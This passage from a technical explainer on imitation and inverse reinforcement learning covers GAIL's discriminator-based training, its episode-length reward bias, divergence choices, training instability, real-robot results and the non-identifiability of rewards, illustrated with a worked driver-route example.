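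The last step of the proof requires entropy. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) studies a linear-programming version without entropy and proves that the apprentice's policy is optimal for the reward given by the multipliers. But other policies may be optimal for the same reward. Without entropy, the original driver's three routes must earn equal reward, and reinforcement learning could return any of them.

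### Feature matching as a special case

Suppose ψ is zero for rewards of the form θ · φ(s, a) and infinite for all others. If the policy's feature expectations match the expert's, ψ* is zero. Otherwise, some θ makes the expert's expected return exceed the policy's by any chosen amount, so ψ* is infinite. The procedure therefore maximises causal entropy subject to matching feature expectations, which is MCE IRL with a linear reward.

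The occupancy measures that match the driver's single feature form a line segment across the triangle, from 80 per cent on road 1 to 80 per cent on road 2. Maximising entropy gives the midpoint of this segment, while matching the full occupancy measure gives the recorded point, which also lies on the segment.

| What the learner matches | Road 1 | Road 2 | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips through C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
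| The whole occupancy measure | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Giving every state-action pair its own feature turns the first row into the second.

Ho and Ermon recover Abbeel and Ng's method, with an entropy term added, by also limiting the length of the list of weights to 1. The penalty ψ* is then the distance between the two lists of feature expectations. The limit does not affect the driver example, because matching 80 per cent needs a weight of only ln 2, or about 0.69. If the driver went through C on 90 per cent of trips, an exact match would need a weight of ln 4.5, or about 1.50. The limit would keep the weight at 1 and the share at 84.5 per cent. Raising the limit reduces the influence of entropy until only Abbeel and Ng's original objective remains.

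This explains why apprenticeship learning can fail to imitate. It relies on a limited class of rewards, and if none of them fits the expert's behaviour, the learner need not behave like the expert. The small class does have a practical advantage. Ho and Ermon cite their earlier work with Gupta, which used linear rewards to train large neural network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions.

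### What the learner gives up

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure doesn't need to choose between the rewards that fit the demonstrations, as long as it stays in the expert's environment. But just as many rewards still fit, and an observer can't learn from the matching why the driver prefers road 1.

Matching the expert's occupancy measure also ties the learner to the expert's mistakes. If the one trip on road 2 was a missed turning, the learner will miss the turning on a tenth of its trips. A learner that knows even a little about the reward can do better than the expert, as Syed and colleagues show in a driving simulator. Their learner knew that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad, but not how much each mattered. One expert drove fast and badly. Averaged over random weights on the three features, this expert scored 8.25, and a learner trained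 with an earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire scored 9.83. A learner that matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly would also score 8.25.

When the environment changes, the old target may be impossible to reach. Suppose roadworks divert half the cars on the road to C straight to B. No policy can now visit C on more than half its trips, so none can match the recorded 0.8. A learner with a reward could plan again on the new map, but one with only an occupancy measure has no information about which part of it mattered to the driver.

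Someone who later decides they want a reward can't always work backwards to one either. The calculation would start from Q, the value of each action, and apply the Bellman equation to every state and action. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), perfect occupancy matching only ensures that the errors in that equation cancel in a weighted sum. On the driver's map, an error of 1 on road 1 could cancel an error of −7 on road 2, because the driver takes road 1 seven times as often.

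### Exact matching of a small sample

Ho and Ermon reject exact matching as a practical method. With a finite sample and a large environment, most entries of the recorded occupancy measure are zero, so a learner that matched it exactly would never visit those state-action pairs. A driver who takes road 2 on one trip in ten has a 35 per cent chance of not taking it in ten trips. A learner trained to match those ten trips exactly would never take road 2. The number of constraints is also an obstacle, since there is one for every state-action pair (more than 900,000 on the Pittsburgh map).

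If outcomes are random, there may be no exact match, because a lucky record, such as the expert's seven wins in ten even gambles, violates the flow constraints.

The remedy is to penalise mismatches instead of forbidding them, as in the table with different values of c. But every such penalty comes from a regulariser on rewards, so choosing how to measure the mismatch amounts to choosing which rewards to treat as plausible, and the ambiguity about rewards remains in a milder form. The penalty that Ho and Ermon chose for GAIL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, allows a very wide range of rewards and adapts to the expert's data.

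### Recordings without actions

Many recordings don't show the expert's actions. A video of someone picking up a cup shows the arm's positions but not the muscle forces. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) therefore uses rewards that depend only on a state and the next state, and it matches the expected discounted number of times each transition occurs. It proves a version of Ho and Ermon's theorem in which IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives the same transition counts as matching them directly.

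The policy itself is no longer unique. On the driver's map, the recorded transitions show 20% of trips going directly from A to B and 80% going from A to C and then to B. Roads 1 and 2 both lead from C to B, so any division of trips between them matches the recorded transitions. An entropy term would make the split even, but Torabi and colleagues leave it out to simplify the theory. They consider the ambiguity acceptable because the imitator only needs to have the same effect on the environment as the expert. That is reasonable if the choice of road doesn't matter, but not if one road has a toll.

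Matching only the states, without the transitions between them, loses more information. Someone running clockwise round a circular track visits the same places as someone running anticlockwise. Torabi and colleagues warn that such methods may fail on cyclic tasks. But matching states can be better when the expert and learner have different bodies. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the example of a slow robot learning from a fast one. The slow robot may be unable to reproduce any of the fast robot's transitions, but it can still pass through the same states.

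### Opponents who change strategy

The gaps in an occupancy measure matter more in games. Suppose a guard would stop anyone who tried a shop's back door, so thieves never try it. Recordings of the guard and the thieves contain no visits to the back door. A learner can match the recordings perfectly and still do nothing when a new thief tries the door.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study this problem for experts in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. They measure the learned policies' distance from equilibrium as the most any one player could gain by switching. If the experts visit every state, an exact match of states and actions recovers their policies and this gain is zero. If they leave some states unvisited, the gain can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the fastest growth possible when rewards are bounded.

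Matching only how often the experts visit each state can fail even when they visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states in which the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step. Another pair of policies visits the three states equally often but earns −1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 6.7 and −10.

The danger is smaller when each expert's policy is the best response to anything the others might do. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a player can then gain at most 2nε/(1 − γ)² by changing policy, where n is the number of players and ε is the average error in a player's action probabilities in the states the experts visit. For two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 4, a fifth of the largest gain possible with rewards between −1 and 1.

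## Training a policy against a discriminator

To match occupancy measures in practice, Ho and Ermon needed a penalty that a program could estimate from samples. They found one in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, such as pictures, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is artificial. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the generator to increase the discriminator's error. If even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the artificial examples have the same distribution as the real ones.

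In GAIL, the policy takes the place of a GAN's generator, and the expert's state-action pairs are the real examples. A GAN's generator can be trained by calculating how small changes to it would alter the discriminator's output. GAIL can't do this for the policy because its actions pass through an environment that the program can't differentiate. Instead, GAIL turns the discriminator's output into a reward and uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy.

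### From a divergence to a classifier

GAIL looks for the policy that minimises

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λ H(π),

where H is the causal entropy and the user chooses its weight, λ ≥ 0. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each occupancy measure with their average, m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2:

D_JS = Σ ρ_π ln(ρ_π/m) + Σ ρ_E ln(ρ_E/m).

The divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal. It is 0.138 between the driver's recorded trips and the maximum entropy policy, which takes road 1 on 40 per cent of trips, road 2 on 40 per cent and the direct road on 20 per cent.

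Nobody can compute the occupancy measure of every state-action pair in a large environment, but a classifier makes this unnecessary. Ho and Ermon show that, apart from a constant, the divergence equals the highest value that any discriminator can achieve for

E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_E[ln(1 − D(s, a))].

D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner. A single pair contributes ρ_π ln D + ρ_E ln(1 − D), and setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the best discriminator:

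D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)).

This choice also corresponds to a regulariser on rewards, as the duality theorem requires. Rewards must be positive, and the regulariser is the expected total of r − ln(1 − e⁻ʳ) over the expert's state-action pairs. This expression is lowest when r is ln 2, or about 0.69. It grows without limit as r approaches zero, and roughly in proportion to r when r is large.

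### The training loop

GAIL starts with a random policy and a random discriminator and repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the learner's pairs and lower it on the expert's.
3. Use −ln D(s, a) as the reward and improve the policy with one step of reinforcement learning. If λ is positive, add λ times the causal entropy to the objective.

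The second step is ordinary supervised learning on pairs labelled by origin, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which protects the policy from noise in the estimated gradient by limiting how far the action probabilities can move in one update.

The training loop needs no transition probabilities. The divergence formula assumes the best possible discriminator for the current policy, but Burnwal and colleagues point out that in practice, implementations don't fully optimise the discriminator before updating the policy.

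### One round on the driver's map

Suppose the learner starts from the maximum entropy policy and the discriminator is the best possible one.

| State and action | Driver | Learner | D | Reward, −ln D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A, direct road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| At A, road to C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| At C, road 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| At C, road 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

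The learner uses road 1 less than the driver does, so road 1 has the higher reward and the policy shifts towards it. If the learner's shares for roads 1 and 2 become 45 and 35 per cent, the next discriminator gives rewards of 0.94 and 0.25, and the difference between the rewards shrinks.

The policy should not simply maximise the first reward. If it moved all of its trips through C onto road 1, D would be 0.53 there and zero on road 2. Road 2 would then have an unlimited reward, and the next update would move the trips back to road 2. Small policy steps reduce this oscillation.

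When the learner matches the driver perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere and every step has a reward of 0.69. That number comes from the regulariser and contains no information about what the driver wants. The earlier rewards came from comparing the driver with one particular learner, so the high reward for road 1 meant only that this learner took it less often than the driver did.

### The 2016 experiments

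Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used a physics simulator and ranged from an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) to a walking figure with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls (Humanoid). The experts were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

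The experiments compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship learning methods with linear rewards. One of these two matches feature expectations, and the other is a game-theoretic method that minimises the worst shortfall on any single feature. Both had the same amount of interaction with the environment as GAIL. The table gives average returns under the true reward for the smallest set of demonstrations in each task.

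| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

GAIL almost always scored at least 70 per cent on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every set of demonstrations, while cloning stayed below 60 per cent even with 240 demonstrations. The linear methods did worse than a random policy on Ant, which suggests that their features did not capture something essential about walking on four legs.

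GAIL did not perform best on every task. In Ho and Ermon's results, feature matching scored slightly higher on Mountain Car for three of the four dataset sizes, although their text says GAIL always beat the other methods on the classic tasks. Behavioral cloning did better on Reacher, where with four demonstrations it scored −11.0, compared with −67.2 for GAIL and −43.2 for random actions. GAIL was about level with cloning at 11 demonstrations and behind again at 18.

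The demonstrations were also sparse. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this setup keeps only every twentieth step of an expert trajectory to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. The results are strong evidence that GAIL can learn complex movements from few recorded steps, but the experts were simulated and had consistent habits.

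### The missing entropy term

Ho and Ermon used the entropy term only on Reacher. With four demonstrations, setting the term's weight λ to 0.001 improved the score from −67.2 to −32.4, a statistically significant gain. On the other eight tasks λ was zero, so the objective had no entropy term, although the derivation started from maximum causal entropy.

In the ideal case this makes no difference, because an exact match already determines the policy without the entropy term. A positive λ can only move the learner away from the match. If the driver's share of trips through C stays at 80 per cent, λ = 1 changes the recorded split from 70 and 10 per cent to about 51 and 29. With λ = 0.001, the split stays within a tenth of a percentage point of the record.

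With limited data or a weak discriminator, many policies can be indistinguishable from the expert's. Suppose the discriminator can observe only whether a trip goes through C. It then cannot distinguish any division between the two roads from the expert's, and with λ = 0, nothing in the objective favours the even split that MaxEnt IRL would choose. The split depends on the initial policy, the design of the networks and the details of training. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from maximum causal entropy, but that principle does little to explain their results.

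### Rewards that favour longer episodes

D never exceeds 1, so −ln D is never negative and an extra step can't reduce the undiscounted return. Most programs implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. When the learner matches the driver perfectly on the driver's map, the two steps of a trip through C give a total reward of 1.39 and the single step of a direct trip gives 0.69, so the learner has an incentive to stop taking the direct road.

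As the learner goes through C more often, D rises on the road to C and falls on the direct road, which reduces the incentive to go through C. The two effects balance when the learner goes through C on about 92 per cent of trips, compared with the driver's 80 per cent.

Ho and Ermon's theory does not predict this error because it assumes endless, discounted tasks, in which every policy's occupancy measure has the same total. The discriminator's best score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus ln 2 times the combined total of the learner's and expert's occupancy measures. The subtracted term is constant in an endless task, but here it grows with the length of the learner's trips, so the learner can lower the score by taking longer trips.

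In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, while the learner moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. If the discriminator compares the fraction of steps that the expert and the learner spend on each action, the reward is 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for moving to the goal and zero for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the learner's has a return of 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as the learner's, but the lowest reward it can assign is zero.

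The same bias can make GAIL look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so every step earned the same reward, regardless of the demonstrations. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning. Walker, Ant and Humanoid episodes also end early after a fall, so part of GAIL's success on these tasks may come from a reward for staying upright. The bias can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length.

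Changing the formula for the reward changes the bias. The reward ln(1 − D) is never positive, so it encourages the learner to end episodes quickly. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a related method meant to keep a reusable reward, uses the log-ratio ln(1 − D) − ln D, which can be positive or negative and is zero at a perfect match. But a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained learner, so most early rewards are negative and the learner may again try to end episodes quickly.

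Kostrikov and colleagues address this problem by treating the end of an episode as a state with its own reward. They add a marker for the finished state to both the expert's and the learner's trajectories, and the discriminator learns how often each is in that state. On the driver's map, a direct trip then includes a second step at B, which earns another 0.69 when the learner matches the expert perfectly. Both kinds of trip now earn 1.39 over two steps, so the learner no longer has an incentive to avoid the direct road.

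The remedy was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for or push blocks as quickly as possible. People provided 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality controller. GAIL's usual reward failed completely without the end state, while the corrected method learned quickly.

### Choosing another divergence

Ho and Ermon also show how other classification losses lead to other measures of mismatch. All of these measures are zero at an exact match, so the choice matters when the learner can't match the expert exactly, perhaps because its policy network is too simple or its body differs from the expert's.

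In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) wrote several imitation methods in this common form. Two of their divergences are the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which average the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. The forward KL averages over what the expert does, and the reverse KL over what the learner does. The table compares the recorded shares of the driver's trips with those of two imperfect learners.

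| Learner | Reverse KL (AIRL) | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes road 1 | 0.357 | infinite | 0.235 |
| Keeps the driver's proportions on 90% of trips but takes a detour the driver never used on 10% | infinite | 0.105 | 0.072 |

Reverse KL places an unbounded penalty on doing anything the expert never does, while forward KL places one on leaving out anything the expert does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite in both cases. Descriptions of GAIL don't always distinguish these divergences. For example, Burnwal and colleagues describe GAIL as minimising the reverse KL, an objective that Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute to AIRL.

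The difference matters when experts solve a task in several ways. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, but the learner's policy can only produce steering angles clustered around one value. Forward KL favours a wide cluster centred on the obstacle because it must cover both groups, while reverse KL can favour choosing one side. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that imitating one way of doing a task is often enough. They find that both cloning and GAIL often blend the alternatives incorrectly, and they recommend reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues place GAIL closer to reverse KL than cloning is. Both findings can hold if GAIL blends less than cloning but more than a method based on reverse KL.

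Ghasemipour and colleagues also designed FAIRL, a version of AIRL for the forward KL. Its reward is −h eʰ, where h is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's. They show that the learner's expected return is then proportional to minus the forward KL. But on the driver's map, with the learner at 40, 40 and 20 per cent, road 1 gets a reward of −0.98 and road 2 gets 0.35. A policy step that treats these rewards as fixed moves the learner away from the driver. A reward that gives the right expected return for the current policy therefore doesn't guarantee that such a step will improve the policy.

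### Unstable training

A discriminator that learns too quickly gives the policy little useful guidance. Four short demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, few enough for a neural network to memorise. The discriminator can then set D close to 1 for almost everything the learner does, so the rewards are all near zero and barely rise when the policy improves.

Overconfidence in the other direction produces very large rewards. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a discriminator often becomes overconfident early in training and mistakes poor behaviour for the expert's. In the notation used here, lowering D from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the reward from 2.3 to 6.9. The survey describes limiting the reward as a way to stabilise policy updates.

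Most remedies restrict the discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues use a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output between similar inputs. *SD2AIL* (2025) instead adds synthetic demonstrations from a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise. In its experiments, the resulting reward correlated more closely with the true reward. Synthetic demonstrations can fill small gaps between recorded ones, but they can't show what the expert would do in an unfamiliar situation.

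*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) focuses on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. GAIL's formula strongly rewards actions that the learner takes too rarely, but its reward for actions taken too often only falls towards zero. The log-ratio reward treats the two kinds of mismatch equally. The paper proposes learning the formula and judging it by how far the trained policy is from the expert.

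Training can be stable even when the policy imitates the expert poorly. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applied GAIL to Klask, a tabletop game in which players move pegs to hit a ball. After about 5 million steps, the discriminator's loss was around 0.68 and its accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent. These are close to the 0.69 and 50 per cent expected from guessing, which is all a discriminator could do against a perfect imitator, but the policy played badly. The researchers found that the discriminator scored positions as more expert-like the closer the peg was to the ball. Its input covered only one moment at a time, so it could not evaluate a sequence of moves. Near-chance accuracy can therefore mean either that the policy behaves like the expert or that the discriminator relies on the wrong features.

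### Half a million trained agents

Published methods often differ in several details at once, so it is hard to know which change helped. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents. They used ten combinations of task and demonstrator, with 11 demonstrations for each.

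Orsini and colleagues confirmed the problem with episode length. Without a reward for the end state, GAIL's formula did much better than the alternatives on tasks where longer episodes went with better performance. This advantage disappeared when the end state was rewarded. They conclude that much of the earlier learning came from the reward's bias rather than from imitation.

Some technical details mattered more than the choice of algorithm. For example, rescaling the observations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the task. The best regulariser for the discriminator was spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were nearly as good. On the four easiest tasks the discriminator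 needed little or no explicit regularisation, which conflicts with earlier advice that a gradient penalty was essential.

The most important finding concerns the source of the demonstrations. Most studies use recordings of trained programs, but Orsini and colleagues could compare these with recordings of people on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

| Choice | Demonstrations from programs | Demonstrations from people |
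|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | Log-ratio | GAIL's −ln D |
| Input to the discriminator | States and actions usually better | States alone better |
| Regularisation | Less important | More important |

People pause, use several strategies and may choose actions for reasons missing from the recorded state. The demonstrators also decided when to stop, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. The learner may therefore be unable to match the demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the Jensen–Shannon penalty helps because it is finite, so no single unmatched state can dominate it. Results from two tasks can't establish this explanation, but they do cast doubt on rankings based only on demonstrations from programs.

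The results also assume tuning with the task's true reward. Orsini and colleagues scored each configuration with that reward and reported a high percentile of the scores, which estimates the result of trying about 13 configurations and keeping the best. Someone who uses imitation learning because no true reward is available can't choose settings this way.

### Reducing practice in the environment

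GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon used 25 million state-action pairs to train policies for tasks such as Hopper and 75 million for Humanoid. A robot taking 20 actions a second would need about two weeks of nonstop operation to complete 25 million steps. They report that TRPO needed a comparable amount of interaction to train the experts with the true reward, so the demonstrations supplied a goal but didn't make learning much faster.

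One reason is that the original algorithm discards old trajectories after each policy update. Kostrikov and colleagues store all past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it to train the discriminator and the policy. Their method, discriminator-actor-critic, needed about a tenth as much practice on average. In principle, the old experience should be reweighted because earlier policies produced it. They omit the weights, which are difficult to estimate, and report that the method works well without them. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of past policies, although the theory requires a comparison with the current policy.

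Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning helped very little in most environments, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to significantly reduce the practice needed. The cloned policy deteriorated quickly because its first updates relied on a discriminator and a value estimate that were still random.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a theoretical explanation. Their bound on the difference between the expert's and the learner's returns includes one term for the initial policy and another for the initial reward. Cloning reduces the first but leaves the second unchanged. They therefore also start with a better reward, the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities. If the expert is soft-optimal and there is no discounting,

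ln π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

This is the true reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential, so it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. A single round of cloning can therefore provide both a policy and an initial reward. Xu and colleagues prove a better bound under mild assumptions and report better results than existing adversarial methods. But the initial reward is only as accurate as the cloned policy, so it may be misleading in states the demonstrations don't cover.

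### Learning on real robots

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained robot arms from scratch without a simulator. Their method, MPAIL2, learns from recordings that omit the demonstrator's actions. It uses a gradient penalty in learning a reward that is high for transitions in the demonstrations and low for the robot's own. Like GAIL, the method is adversarial, but it does not use GAIL's classifier or the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

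MPAIL2 also learns a world model, which predicts the result of an action. The robot uses this model to compare many possible plans before it moves. Han and colleagues trained each method three times per task and measured success rates. The "best" rows show results for the saved version of the policy with the highest success rate, and the "final" row shows results for the version at the end of training.

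| Method | Pushing a block | Picking up and placing | Placing a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| MPAIL2, final | 62% | 68% | 35% |
| MPAIL2 without planning, best | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Discriminator-actor-critic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 94% | 12% | 34% |

MPAIL2 learned the pick-and-place task in under 40 minutes, including resetting objects and updating the networks. Discriminator-actor-critic never succeeded with the same practice time, even after Han and colleagues improved it with parts of their own design. A reinforcement learning method with rewards and recorded actions also scored zero on all three tasks. The comparison therefore shows that 40 minutes was very little time for methods without a world model, but it doesn't show that they could never learn the tasks.

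Planning was most useful early in training, while the reward was still changing. The planner then succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy alone, because the policy lagged behind the latest reward. After the reward settled, the policy did better than the planner. The world model also had to learn separately from the reward. When Han and colleagues let errors in the reward and value estimates change the model's representation of its observations, the representation collapsed in four of five runs, and the reward could no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour.

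The difference between the best and final versions shows that instability remains a problem. On the block-pushing task, the final version of MPAIL2 did worse than cloning. Choosing the best version required success labels, which the method didn't use during training. Han and colleagues say that finding a practical stopping rule is still an open problem.

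## How much of the reward can be recovered

Once a GAIL learner matches the expert, its discriminator gives every action the same reward. An observer who wants to know what the driver wants therefore needs a method that keeps a reward, such as MCE IRL. But one environment is not enough to work out the reward, even if the observer knows the driver's whole policy and knows that it is soft-optimal.

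### One free number for each state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain possible. They assume that the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and the expert's policy π, which gives every action some probability. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its soft value:

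r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The proof is short.

1. Under this reward, r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) equals ln π(a | s) + v(s).
2. Exponentiate this and add it up over the actions. The probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1, so the logarithm of the total is v(s), which means that v solves the soft Bellman equations.
3. Those equations have only one solution when γ is below 1. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows why: one round of the equations shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by at least a factor of γ. So v is the soft value, and exp(Q − V) gives back π.
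4. In the other direction, any reward that makes π soft-optimal satisfies π = exp(Q − V). Rearranging this gives the formula with v = V.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The policy therefore leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state.

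The free part of the formula, v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), is potential shaping with −v as the potential, averaged over the next states. The behaviour of an expert who never randomises rules out far fewer rewards, as the example of the driver who always goes direct showed. A soft-optimal driver sometimes uses road 2, so a reward of −100 there would affect how often the driver takes it. Soft optimality also fixes the scale of the reward, but only because the observer already knows how much weight the expert gives to entropy. If that weight is λ, the first term becomes λ ln π(a | s), and doubling both λ and v doubles the reward without changing the policy.

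The driver in the example goes through C on 80 per cent of trips and then splits evenly between the two roads from there. The trip ends at B, so v(B) is 0, but v(A) and v(C) can take any value. Changing v(A) adds the same amount to every trip. Changing v(C) moves reward between the step into C and the step out of it. Suppose the direct road earns 0. If v(C) is ln 2, the driver gets ln 2 for driving to C and nothing for leaving it. If v(C) is ln 4, the driver gets nothing for driving to C and ln 2 for leaving it by either road. Every route has the same total under both rewards, so both produce the same policy.

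Suppose a car park opens at C, where the driver can end the trip for a reward of 0. Under the first reward, all three options at C are worth 0, so a driver who reaches C parks with probability 1/3. Under the second, parking has weight 1 and each of the two roads has weight 2, so the probability is 1/5. The observer could not work out which prediction is right from trips recorded before the car park opened, however many there were.

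Cao and colleagues ran a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions and gave the program the exact policy and transition probabilities. From six random starting points, the program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none was the true reward.

### When the path formula treats the expert as myopic

In the path form of MaxEnt IRL, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(total reward) times the probabilities of its transitions. Cao and colleagues remark that methods built on this formula tacitly assume a demonstrator who considers only the immediate reward. They compare the formula's factor for each step, exp(r(s, a)), with that of a soft-optimal agent, exp(r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)). The two agree only if v is the same in every state.

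This is too strong as a description of MaxEnt IRL in general. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the values cancel along a trip, as shaping potentials do, leaving only v(end) − v(start), which is the same for every trip between the same two places. The formula then describes an agent who plans to the end of the trip. With a reward of ln 2 for driving to C, a myopic driver would go there on two thirds of trips. The path formula gives four fifths, because it counts both roads leading on from C. Cao and colleagues note in an appendix that the formula and the soft-optimal agent agree when transitions are deterministic.

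The remark does hold when outcomes are random. Suppose again that roadworks close road 2 on half the days and that the driver finds out only on reaching C. Leaving C earns 0 every day. A soft-optimal driver goes through C on 80 per cent of trips. When both roads are open, the driver takes each equally often, which accounts for 20 per cent of all trips per road. When road 2 is closed, the driver takes road 1, which accounts for another 40 per cent. The path formula can reproduce these shares only if road 1 is worth ln 2 more on the days when road 2 is closed. That ln 2 is the value of having a choice at C, and fitting the formula has moved it into the reward.

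Cao and colleagues find the same effect in a version of guided cost learning with random transitions and a time-varying reward. Given enough trajectories from a soft-optimal expert, the fitted reward is ln π plus a constant for each time step. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour but is not guaranteed to work with other transition probabilities. Discounting also breaks the cancellation, because γv(s′) no longer offsets v(s′).

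### Choosing one reward by convention

An observer who needs a single reward can fix v by convention. Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward ln π. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead propose choosing the reward with the smallest average square among all those that fit, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. On the driver's map, their choice spreads the attraction of C evenly over the two steps of the trip.

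The table compares four rewards that predict the same trips on the original map. The last two columns give their predictions if roadworks divert the road to C straight to B, and if the car park opens.

| Reward | Direct road | Road to C | Each road out of C | Share taking the diverted road | Share of visitors to C who park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For driving to C | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
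| For leaving C | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 20% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| Least squares | −0.46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 64% | 31% |

Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule selects one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations but does not remove the ambiguity. Two observers who apply the rule to the same data will select the same reward, but it may not be the expert's.

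Economists dealt with this problem earlier, using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a worker choosing between job offers, for example, maximises a reward plus a private random shock for each offer, like the driver's hidden route advantages. Kang proves that with independent Gumbel shocks of mean zero and unit scale, this model and MCE IRL lead to the same policy and the same data. So one cannot tell from the data whether choices vary because of hidden shocks or because the agent values entropy.

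The Lucas critique is the economists' argument for wanting the true reward. Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so forecasting the effect of a new tax requires knowing the preferences behind those rules.

Magnac and Thesmar published the classical identification result for these models in 2002. In the form that Kang calls the anchor-action assumption, the analyst fixes the reward of one action, a₀, in every state. The formula for compatible rewards then becomes an equation for v:

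v(s) = r(s, a₀) − ln π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′).

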